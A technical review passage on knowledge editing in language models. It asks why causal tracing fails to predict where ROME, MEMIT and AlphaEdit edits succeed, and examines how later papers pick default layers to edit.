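The ROME result for GPT-2 XL is the best single piece of evidence against the ceiling objection, because it uses the same method and score as the headline regression. Hase and colleagues edited 14 of that model's 48 layers and used a ten-layer tracing window. Layer choice left 30% of the variance unexplained, nearly six times as much as in GPT-J, and tracing still added only 0.1 points. GPT-2 XL is also the ROME paper's main model, and the model in which the averaged traces had matched the averaged edits.

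The results are similar for MEMIT and the two fine-tuning methods in GPT-J. The choice of edit layer leaves between 22% and 32% of the variance in edit success unexplained, and tracing accounts for less than a hundredth of it.

The leftover variance in these tests may be noise that no measurement of the model could predict. Fact forcing provides a check, because it uses the same facts, traces and two fine-tuning methods. There, the regressions showed a relation more than ten times as large as the one for error injection. So the tracing scores aren't too noisy to predict anything, and the outcome of fine-tuning isn't too random to be predicted.

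Paraphrase scores are harder to interpret. They vary a lot within layers, so there is no ceiling problem, and tracing explains a further 2.4 percentage points of the variance for ROME. That is well beyond chance but small, about 3% of the variance that layer leaves unexplained. The regression tables don't give the direction of the relation, but plots of a combined score, the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores, show a somewhat negative relation at most layers. Except at the last layer, the rewrite and neighborhood scores are high nearly everywhere, so most of the variation in the combined score probably comes from the paraphrase score. If so, ROME's edits generalise slightly worse for facts with stronger traces, and an editor who chose layers by tracing would tend to choose worse ones.

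The neighborhood scores provide little evidence because they are also near their ceiling. The average stayed above 0.90 at every layer with all four methods, and tracing added 0.5 points for ROME.

The zsRE results are consistent with the rest but less complete. With ROME in GPT-J, the edit layer alone accounts for 79.5% of the variance in rewrite scores and tracing alone for 4.2%. The paper has no regression with both, so we can't tell how much of that 4.2% would remain after controlling for the layer. The plots for individual layers show almost no relation between tracing and rewrite scores, which suggests that very little would remain.

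The team also tried locating facts with representation zeroing, which starts from a normal run on a clean prompt, sets the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in a window of five layers, and measures how much the correct answer's probability falls. Unlike tracing, this tests whether the activations are necessary. The zeroing scores were also close to uncorrelated with edit success, which is evidence against the idea that tracing failed because it doesn't measure necessity. This held for the combined score as well as the rewrite score. The combined score matters because the comparison with rewrite scores has the same ceiling problem as the headline result.

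Most facts may also be spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer hits part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues selected facts with concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak layer reached half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. For ROME, the layer accounted for 92.7% of the variance in this group, and tracing added 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 XL result because the group is small and has the same ceiling, but it doesn't suggest that concentrated facts behave differently.

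These checks answer most of the ceiling objection. The figures of 94.7% and 0.1% are weak evidence by themselves, and they don't measure how unimportant tracing is. The stronger evidence is that tracing added so little even in the tests where it had much more variation left to explain.

### What tracing still shows, and how far the result reaches

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where a model's activations carry factual information as it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where to change the weights. They don't conclude that the method is useless or its findings wrong. They credit it with revealing the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and note that the 2022 editing experiments also favoured that token and the MLP weights.

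However, the evidence about tokens, like the evidence about layers, consists of two sets of averages that agree. The team acknowledges in a footnote that a fact-by-fact regression would be a stronger test of whether tracing predicts the best token to edit, but they didn't run one because their experiments compare only layers.

Their advice to edit early-to-middle layers depends on what an editor wants to preserve. An edit to an island's location can leave the model treating the island as a university campus, which the ROME paper calls essence drift. To estimate this drift, the team had the unedited model write five short continuations of "[subject] is a" and measured how much less likely the edited model was to produce the same text. On this measure, later layers were generally better places to edit than earlier ones, the opposite of the trend on most other scores. Including this measure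 in the average score shrank the differences between layers and moved the best results slightly towards the middle of the network. The team also tuned each method's parameters using its results at layer 6 in GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, which could have given those layers some advantage in the comparison.

The paper lists several limitations. The experiments used two datasets of short English prompts about simple relations between a subject and an object, and results may differ for other kinds of knowledge. GPT-J was the largest model tested, and the conclusions may not hold for bigger ones. The researchers located facts only at the level of layers, and all their editing methods changed MLP weights. A method that identified particular neurons, or a chain of components that work together, might predict edit success better than a layer-wide trace.

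## Why an edit can work where tracing finds little

ROME worked at nearly every layer of GPT-J that Hase and colleagues tried, including layers where a fact's own trace was weak. There are four main explanations, and several could be true together. The edit may outweigh what the other layers contribute. Tracing and editing may measure different properties of a layer. The model may recall a fact by several routes at once. The traces may also vary too much with wording and method to locate a fact precisely.

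### Overriding what other layers add

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at earlier or later layers. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose that five layers each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", while layer 20 adds nothing for any city. Restoring layer 20's clean output in a noised run recovers nothing, so its tracing effect is zero. But an edit that makes layer 20 add 12 points for "Paris" would put "Paris" ahead by 12 to 10, even though the five layers still add their points for "Seattle". If these were the only two candidates, "Paris" would get a probability of about 88%.

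ROME can edit a layer where tracing finds little because its update equation has no term for where the old fact is stored. The update closes the gap $v_* - Wk_*$ between the new value and the layer's current output, whatever that output contains. The equation has a solution at any layer where $C$, the statistics of typical keys, is invertible and the key $k_*$ is nonzero.

Solving the equation doesn't guarantee a successful edit, since it is just as solvable at GPT-J's last layer, where edits fail. Edits work at the other layers because of the search for $v_*$. ROME runs the rest of the network during that search, so the loss already reflects anything the later layers add in favour of "Seattle", and gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model output the new answer despite it.

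Hase and colleagues raise an objection to their own hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Meng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from layer swapping when they conjectured that any middle layer would work. The objection seems weaker for ROME than for layer swapping, because ROME finds a new vector to suit each layer, while swapping moves a layer's output to another place.

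Layers can also partly cancel each other's outputs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). The correction grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution. In such models the next layer might cancel part of an injected vector, although ROME's search can favour directions that survive. GPT-2 doesn't show the effect and GPT-J wasn't tested, so we can conclude little from the study about the 2023 results.

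Some evidence suggests that edited facts take a different route through the network. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting edits layer by layer and use it to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. They applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which words ranked highest. Before the edit, "Cape", probably from "Cape Town", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. An edit at layer 7, where the trace peaked, gave similar results.

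If the edit had replaced the old birthplace where the model stored it, the new one should appear at a similar depth. Its early arrival fits overriding better. However, this is a single case, and "Germany" may arrive early only because ROME optimises for a high probability, which makes the edit's signal stronger than the original.

If edits work by overriding the old fact, that fact can also survive the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes earlier work in which edited models returned to the original answer under adversarial prompts. But in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial graph of 2,048 entities and found that ROME edits also distorted the representations of entities they didn't target. The distortion was worse when the edit moved a fact further from its original place in the graph. So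 an edit may disrupt old information as well as outweigh it.

A direct test would measure how much each unedited layer contributes to the old answer before and after an edit. If those contributions stay about the same, the edit is outweighing them. If they fall sharply, the edit works by suppressing them, and the simple overriding explanation is wrong. Hase and colleagues left testing their hypothesis to future work.

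### Different interventions on different inputs

Tracing restores activations while the model runs on a damaged prompt, whereas editing changes the model's weights, usually using an intact prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore treat where a fact shows up and where to edit it as separate questions.

A little calculus shows how far apart the two can be. Let $g$ be the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to a layer's output, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes there. Then, approximately,

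$$\text{tracing effect} \approx g_{\text{noised}}(o)\cdot(v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{noised}}), \qquad \text{edit effect} \approx g_{\text{clean}}(o^*)\cdot\delta$$

where $o$ is the true answer, $o^*$ the new one, and $\delta$ the change that the edit makes to the layer's output. Tracing can only put back the difference between the clean and noised outputs. If a layer's output barely changes when the subject is noised, its tracing effect is near zero, however sensitive the rest of the network is to that layer. An editor can choose any $\delta$ and will pick one that the later layers respond to. Real edits are too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the difference in freedom remains.

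The fact-forcing experiment tested part of this explanation by giving editing the same noised input and target answer as tracing. Tracing effects were then modestly related to edit success for fine-tuning, but hardly at all for ROME. The mismatch in inputs therefore matters somewhat, but it can't be the main reason that tracing fails to predict ROME's success. A better candidate is the freedom to choose $\delta$, which fact forcing did not restrict. One could test this by limiting an edit to reproducing the layer's own clean output, then gradually relaxing the limit. Under the strictest limit, edit success should match the tracing effect almost by construction. If the relation held as the limit was relaxed, the freedom to choose $\delta$ would not explain why tracing fails to predict edit success.

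Tracing doesn't always predict where edits work in masked diffusion models, either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers these models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream kept working well beyond the layers with strong tracing effects.

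Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models (rank correlations of 0.90 or more), so a quirk of tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream. But these comparisons use layer averages, so even LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't show that tracing a particular fact would help edit it.

The best layers to edit also depend on what is being added and how. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B new material by training small add-on matrices while freezing the original weights. When they confined the training to a quarter of the layers, late layers worked best for factual associations and early layers for the meanings of new words. ROME also writes facts but does best in early-to-middle layers, so the difference probably has more to do with the method than with where models store facts.

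### Several routes to the same answer

The mismatch between tracing and editing led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J retrieve a fact. They blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to other tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation cut the answer's probability by 35–45%, and blocking attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%. The relation mattered at earlier layers than the subject did, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token first.

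They then looked at the state of the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of its 50 highest-scoring words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", these related words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

In the final step, attention picks one attribute out of this mixture. For 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's contribution to the last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word. On average, this happened at about two layers per prompt. In 30% of these cases (39% in GPT-J), the weights of an attention head linked the subject to the answer. So even for a simple fact, some of the relevant weights can be in the upper attention layers, which a trace of MLP outputs doesn't restore.

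This helps explain why an MLP edit can still succeed. The upper heads read the subject's last token, which is where ROME writes. An edit there changes the heads' input, even if the original link between subject and answer remains in their weights.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined the last step more closely, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, and mixed heads do both. MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

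Most of these components can't determine the answer alone, but the model answers "Italy" because all of them raise its score. The heads that read the subject respond to it regardless of what the prompt asks. One of them still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. In a model that adds up separate contributions like this, a strong new contribution could outweigh the old ones.

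*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that models have several functionally equivalent paths for computing the same fact, and that these paths often skip layers. Interventions can make the model use these paths, but it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper ones in an ordinary run or whether they are remnants of training. An edit may work in either case, because a path that the model rarely uses could still carry an edited fact to the output.

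*One Mask to Rule Them All* points out that redundancy also makes the success of edits more puzzling in one respect. If a fact has several routes to the output, a change to one layer has to counteract all of them. Redundancy can therefore explain why single layers have weak traces, but explaining why a local edit works also requires something like overriding.

Self-repair creates a similar difficulty. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, the random disabling of components during training,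 caused self-repair, but this model had been trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if removing it does little harm, because later layers can compensate. This self-repair is a problem for localization by zeroing activations, the alternative that Hase and colleagues tried, but less so for causal tracing, which restores activations instead of removing them. If later layers also repaired an injected falsehood, ROME's edits would often fail. They rarely do, probably because ROME's search accounts for how later layers respond. Self-repair therefore better explains why a fact is hard to remove than why it is easy to overwrite.

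If redundancy were the main reason for the 2023 result, traces should predict edit success better for facts concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues found 74 such facts, and traces did not predict edit success any better for them, although the test was small and nearly all the edits succeeded.

### Traces that move with wording and method

Finally, the traces may be wrong, or at least less precise than they look. Benz and colleagues traced two facts in GPT-2 XL, the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle, using three wordings of each.

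| Prompt | Layer where the trace peaked |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

Someone using the first prompt to choose a layer would choose a different one using the second. But these are a few illustrative cases, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region of the network. Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper study before anyone draws firm conclusions. They also didn't check whether the best layer to edit moved with the trace.

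The layer where a trace peaks can shift systematically with the form in which knowledge is expressed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports traces of general rules in GPT-J, averaged over many prompts. The traces peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of the rules, and at layers 13–15 for specific instances. The model may process these forms in different places, in which case the traces are accurate but the rule has no single location.

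Causal tracing results also depend on the measure used. Zhang and Nanda added noise to the subject in GPT-2 XL and found that, measured by the answer's probability, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times those at its middle tokens. When they instead measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and a rival, the ratio fell to 0.77, making the last token look less important than the middle ones.

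Tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from a task about names in a sentence. Restoring one group of attention heads fully recovered the model's preference for the right name when the prompt was corrupted by swapping names, but recovered only about half of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise. Noise seems to have damaged later parts of the mechanism too, so a component can carry the right information and still get a low score.

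Traces also depend on which part of the prompt one corrupts. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the relation words instead of the subject. Across 1,207 prompts, the strongest effects then appeared in higher MLP layers and in middle-to-upper attention layers. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store relations and entities separately. They may be right, but the trace alone doesn't show it. Noise on "is in the city of" removes different information from noise on "Space Needle", so one would expect restoration to work in different places.

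Their editing results add some support. ROME edits to GPT-J that targeted the relation succeeded every time on the relation test, but only 31% of the time on the entity test. Edits that targeted the entity succeeded 91% of the time on the relation test. The two kinds of edit therefore aren't interchangeable, but this asymmetry could arise from where each edit writes, even if the model had stored the original fact as one unit.

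Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic study of wording in *Knowledge Localization*. They looked for "knowledge neurons", the individual MLP neurons that seem most responsible for an answer, and checked whether rewordings of a fact led to the same ones. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording of a fact, divided by the number found for any wording. If three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {f, g}, only c repeats among the seven neurons, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14.

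Chen and colleagues classed 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent under all three localization methods they tried, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold they chose, but even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8B had average scores below 0.2.

They then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. Zeroing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues instead propose "query localization", the idea that neurons belong to particular queries and attention selects which neurons the model uses.

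ROME's edits usually carry over to rewordings, probably because ROME writes at the subject's last token and CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's name unchanged. The key that triggers the edit is therefore nearly the same each time, even if the model originally used different neurons for each wording. Those neurons can differ and still lie in the same layer, so differences between them don't show how much a layer-wide trace would shift.

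Sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the 2023 null result very well. Hase and colleagues used the same prompt to trace each fact, edit it, and compute the rewrite score. Even if where a fact is stored depends on the wording of the query, tracing with that prompt should still have predicted how well an edit with the same prompt would work.

Random error in the traces could have hidden a relation with edit success, but probably not a strong one. Such error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the traces' reliability, the share of their variance that is real signal. Within layers, the same traces had a correlation of about 0.3 with fine-tuning success in the fact-forcing task, so that square root must be at least about 0.3. The corresponding correlation for MEMIT's ordinary edits in GPT-J was about 0.06. With error-free traces, it would have been at most roughly 0.2 (0.06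 / 0.3), if the edit scores themselves contain little error.

### Which explanations fit together

Overriding and the difference between interventions are nearly the same explanation. Overriding describes how an edit can succeed at a layer that contributes little to the original answer, and the difference between interventions explains why tracing gives such a layer a low score. Redundant recall is compatible with both. Unstable traces are partly an alternative to the other three, because the less accurate a trace is, the less need there is to explain why an edit works outside the layers it identifies.

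The difference between interventions has been tested most directly, through fact forcing, and the results partly supported it. Researchers have shown that redundant recall and unstable traces exist, but little evidence links either to edit success. The missing experiment for unstable traces is fairly simple. It would average each fact's trace over many rewordings and test whether the average predicts edit success better than a single trace does. Overriding fits the most observations, including ROME's success at almost every layer, but the evidence for it is still mostly indirect.

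## How ROME's successors choose where to edit

Whatever explains the 2023 result, tracing each fact before editing it does almost nothing to improve the edit. Most methods that followed ROME don't do this anyway. Their developers improved the update equation and kept using a fixed layer or block of layers for every edit. The name "locate-then-edit" can therefore be misleading, because researchers usually do the locating at most once per model, on an average over many facts, and often take the result from someone else's code.

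### MEMIT's block of layers

Meng and colleagues chose the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, layers 3 to 8, from causal traces averaged over 501 facts. In the larger GPT-NeoX, they edited layers 6 to 10.

GPT-J's traces differed from GPT-2 XL's in that restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers, at the subject's last token, had a strong effect. Meng and colleagues attributed this to the recognition of names that span several tokens. But blocking the attention outputs at that token didn't change the pattern of recovery, so they still edited only MLP layers.

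Meng and colleagues also tested their choice of layers by editing five sets of MLP layers, four inside the region with strong tracing effects and one among the late layers, where the effects were weak. Within the strong region, sets with more layers did better on efficacy, generalisation and specificity. The late set did considerably worse, and so did edits to attention weights. They concluded that these results confirm the importance of the causal analysis to MEMIT's performance.

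That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison can't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of depth. It included only one set of layers outside the traced region, and that set was late in the model. Hase and colleagues later found that early-to-middle layers gave the best edits in GPT-J regardless of a fact's own tracing results, and this alone would produce the same result. A better test would compare blocks that are at similar depths but have different tracing effects.

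### PMET, R-ROME and EMMET

The next three methods each changed a different part of the update.

PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, changes the target of the gradient search. MEMIT searches for a new residual stream state at the top of its block and edits the MLP layers to produce the whole difference. The residual stream also contains attention outputs, so some of that difference may not belong in the MLP layers. PMET searches for changes to the attention and MLP outputs together, then discards the attention part and writes only the MLP part into the weights.

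R-ROME repairs a flaw in ROME's code. ROME's published equation uses a single key $k_*$ throughout, averaged over random prefixes, but the released code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the plain prompt in others. The denominator $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*$ is always positive with a single key, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, and dividing by it then produces an enormous change to the weights. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's occasional collapses after a single edit to this mismatch and introduced R-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere.

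EMMET extends ROME's exact constraint to many facts at once. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli required every new key in a batch to return its value exactly, while disturbing the old keys as little as possible. In the notation used for MEMIT, the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^T C_0^{-1}$$

For a single fact this is ROME's update again.

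None of these three changes depends on tracing, because a developer can apply each at any layer, as with ROME's original update. Better scores from any of them are therefore not evidence that tracing found the right place to edit.

### AlphaEdit's projection

A single edit disturbs other facts only slightly, but the damage adds up over thousands of edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, attribute this to how earlier methods balance the error on new facts against the error on facts to preserve. MEMIT minimises the sum of the two errors, so it can damage old facts somewhat to fit the new ones better. AlphaEdit instead confines the update to directions that the preserved facts don't use.

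Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the knowledge to preserve, and $V_0$ the values that the layer returns for them, so that $WK_0 = V_0$. If a change $\Delta'$ satisfies $\Delta' K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta')K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

and every preserved key returns the same value as before, however large the change is. Fang and colleagues call the set of such changes the null space of $K_0$.

Fang and colleagues estimate the stored keys much as ROME and MEMIT do, from 100,000 samples drawn from Wikipedia. That gives $K_0$ 100,000 columns, too many to work with directly. They use the smaller square matrix $K_0K_0^T$, which has the same null space. They compute its eigenvectors, keep those with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection

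$$P = \hat U \hat U^T$$

Multiplying any change $\Delta$ by $P$ removes the part that would act on the preserved keys. In real models the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only the directions that appear in the sample.

AlphaEdit then looks for the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

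The first term fits the new facts. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between the desired and current outputs, the change to the weights is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

Fang and colleagues give MEMIT's counterpart for repeated edits as

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R\,K_1^T\,(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$$

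AlphaEdit drops the $K_0K_0^T$ term because the projection $P$ already protects the old keys. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, a developer computes it only once for each layer.

The two-dimensional example from the explanation of ROME shows the effect. There $W$ was the identity matrix, and the edit had to make the key $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$. Suppose now that all the old keys lie along the first axis. The projection then keeps only the second axis, and AlphaEdit's formula gives

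$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The old key $(1,0)$ still returns exactly $(1,0)$, whereas ROME's update changed that output to $(1.4, 0)$ when the old keys lay mostly along that axis. The new key returns $(2,1)$, only halfway to its target, because of the penalty on the size of the update. That penalty matters less for longer keys, and with a key three times as long, the edit would go 90% of the way. AlphaEdit can write a fact only through the part of the fact's key outside the preserved directions, so if the new key lay entirely along the first axis, the projection would remove the whole edit.

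### How much AlphaEdit improves on MEMIT

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, without resetting the model between batches. The table gives their CounterFact results as percentages, using the success counts from the ROME paper.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
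| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection, a single line of code, to most locate-then-edit methods improves performance by 36.7% on average. The paper's introduction, though, describes 36.7% as AlphaEdit's gain over the best competing methods. When they added the line to MEMIT and to PRUNE and RECT, two methods designed to limit the damage from editing, editing scores rose by 28.24% on average and scores on general language tasks by 42.65%.

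AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT is largest on LLaMA3-8B. On GPT-J, MEMIT already succeeded on nearly every edit, and AlphaEdit's projection mainly reduced the damage to neighbouring subjects. Even with AlphaEdit, the neighborhood score fell by 22 points on LLaMA3-8B and 8 on GPT-J. This may be because the neighbouring subjects' keys overlap with the edited ones in directions that rarely appear in the Wikipedia sample.

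Some of AlphaEdit's lead on LLaMA3-8B may come from protecting earlier edits rather than from the projection. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the other methods the same protection and tested nine of them on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of the edited prompts, PMET and EMMET for 97.0% each, and AlphaEdit for 95.6%. They counted only exact matches, a stricter test than the one in the table above. On this measure, the choice of update equation made little difference. However, they set aside how well each method preserves unrelated knowledge, where a projection should help most.

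Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran AlphaEdit's experiments with the released code. On CounterFact, all three scores came within 1.1 points of the published ones on every model. They couldn't reproduce the score for whether the edited model's longer texts fit the new fact. On LLaMA3-8B it was 3.4 instead of the published 32.4, and they left the discrepancy unresolved.

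They then tested AlphaEdit with more than 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried. Its scores held up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing also reduced performance on general tasks and made models less reliable at refusing harmful requests. The equations make such a decline plausible, because the null space has a limited number of dimensions and each batch of edits adds keys that later batches have to avoid disturbing.

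Suresh and Hariharan also warn that AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on a correct locating step. If an editor targets the wrong token or module, they argue, the update avoids the wrong directions. This seems right for the token, because the method needs a key that represents the subject, but less right for the layer. If a layer's output stays the same at every token of some text, so does everything computed from it, whether or not that layer stores the facts in the text. The projection should therefore protect old knowledge at any layer where the sampled keys are representative. AlphaEdit's equation, like ROME's, has no term for where a fact is stored.

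### Default layers in shared code

Fang and colleagues describe the locating step in one sentence: researchers first locate influential parameters through causal tracing and then edit them. Their contribution begins after that step, so someone who adds their projection to MEMIT can keep editing the same layers.

Many researchers get those layers from EasyEdit, a public code library that implements editing methods under one interface. Its configuration files list the layers to edit for particular methods and models, so a researcher who runs ROME with one of these files doesn't need to run causal tracing.

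In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) used EasyEdit's public settings for several of the methods they compared with their own. The layer numbers start from zero, so layer 5 here is what Hase and colleagues call layer 6.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 5 | 5 |
| AlphaEdit | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 21 | 27 |
| UltraEdit | 11–15 and 18–24 | 18–26 |

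The layer settings for LLaMA3-8B range from layer 4 to layer 24 across these methods. UltraEdit, which computes its weight changes in one step without a gradient search, edits none of the layers that ROME or AlphaEdit edits. The settings should roughly agree if they recorded where the model stores its facts, so they are better read as the layers where each method is expected to work.

Some of the layer numbers match older settings for GPT-J. ROME's default is also layer 5, and Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline also used layer 21, which they chose by testing every layer. The matches don't prove that anyone copied the numbers, since a new search might have given the same layers.

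The reuse is clearer in *COMPKE*, a benchmark of complex questions by Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025). They ran ROME at layer 5 and MEMIT at layers 3 to 8 in LLaMA3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. These are the same settings used for GPT-J, although the three models have 32, 28 and 36 layers. Early layers may well be a good choice in all three, but there is reason to check, because Choe and colleagues found through tracing that early attention layers matter more in Qwen models than in GPT or LLaMA models.

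Poor results on a new model are hard to interpret when nobody has checked the choice of layer. Jeong and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact. After 3,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct still predicted 80% of the new answers correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted none, down from 88% after 1,000 edits. They edited the same layers in both models, but in Qwen the step size for the gradient search was five times as large and the limit on the size of the change was looser. The collapse may have nothing to do with the layers. A layer sweep could settle whether it does, and without one a weak baseline may reflect its settings more than its method.

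Jeong and colleagues used KLOD, a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the model's other predictions, to edit layer 22 in the LLaMA model and layer 6 in the Qwen model instead of those early layers. They followed an earlier fine-tuning method that selects the layer for each model. After editing, both models predicted more than 99% of the new answers correctly.

In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues are unusually open in acknowledging that they copied most of their settings from AlphaEdit and took the "decisive layers" for their two models from EasyEdit. All nine methods in their comparison therefore relied on someone else's choice of layers, which may itself have been copied.

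### What recent papers write about tracing

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues define the decisive layer as the one where changing the subject token's state most effectively steers the model towards the new answer. They say causal tracing finds this layer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same definition in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* and call tracing a widely adopted approach.

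This definition combines two measurements that Hase and colleagues found to be almost unrelated for individual facts. Tracing concerns the model's original answer, so finding the layer that best steers the model towards a new answer would require testing edits at each layer.

Other recent descriptions are similar. Suresh and Hariharan write that locate-then-edit methods first identify the layer and the key-value pair that encode a target fact. Jeong and colleagues say ROME uses tracing to identify the MLP layers that matter for recall. Their account of the 2022 paper is accurate, but they don't cite the 2023 result.

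Of these papers, only *COMPKE* clearly notes the failure. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues as finding that tracing doesn't always reliably identify the best location for an edit. In another appendix, they write that ROME uses tracing to "pinpoint the exact layer" that encodes a fact. ROME as designed doesn't do this, because it edits the same layer for every fact. Cheng and colleagues' own settings fix that layer at 5.

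Fang and colleagues also cite the 2023 paper, but in their main text they mention it only as an example of work that modifies MLP layers. The citation is correct, because Hase and colleagues did edit MLP layers, but it leaves out what they found.

The next table lists the layer choices in five papers, with separate rows where a paper used several methods. These papers are only a selection from the field, so the table can't show how common any of these practices is.

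| Paper | Method and model | Layers | Basis for the choice | Use of the 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (2022) | MEMIT, GPT-J | 3–8 | Average traces with MLP outputs blocked | Predates it |
| Fang and colleagues (2024) | AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B | 4–8 in EasyEdit | Tracing, described in general terms | Cited for another point in the main text |
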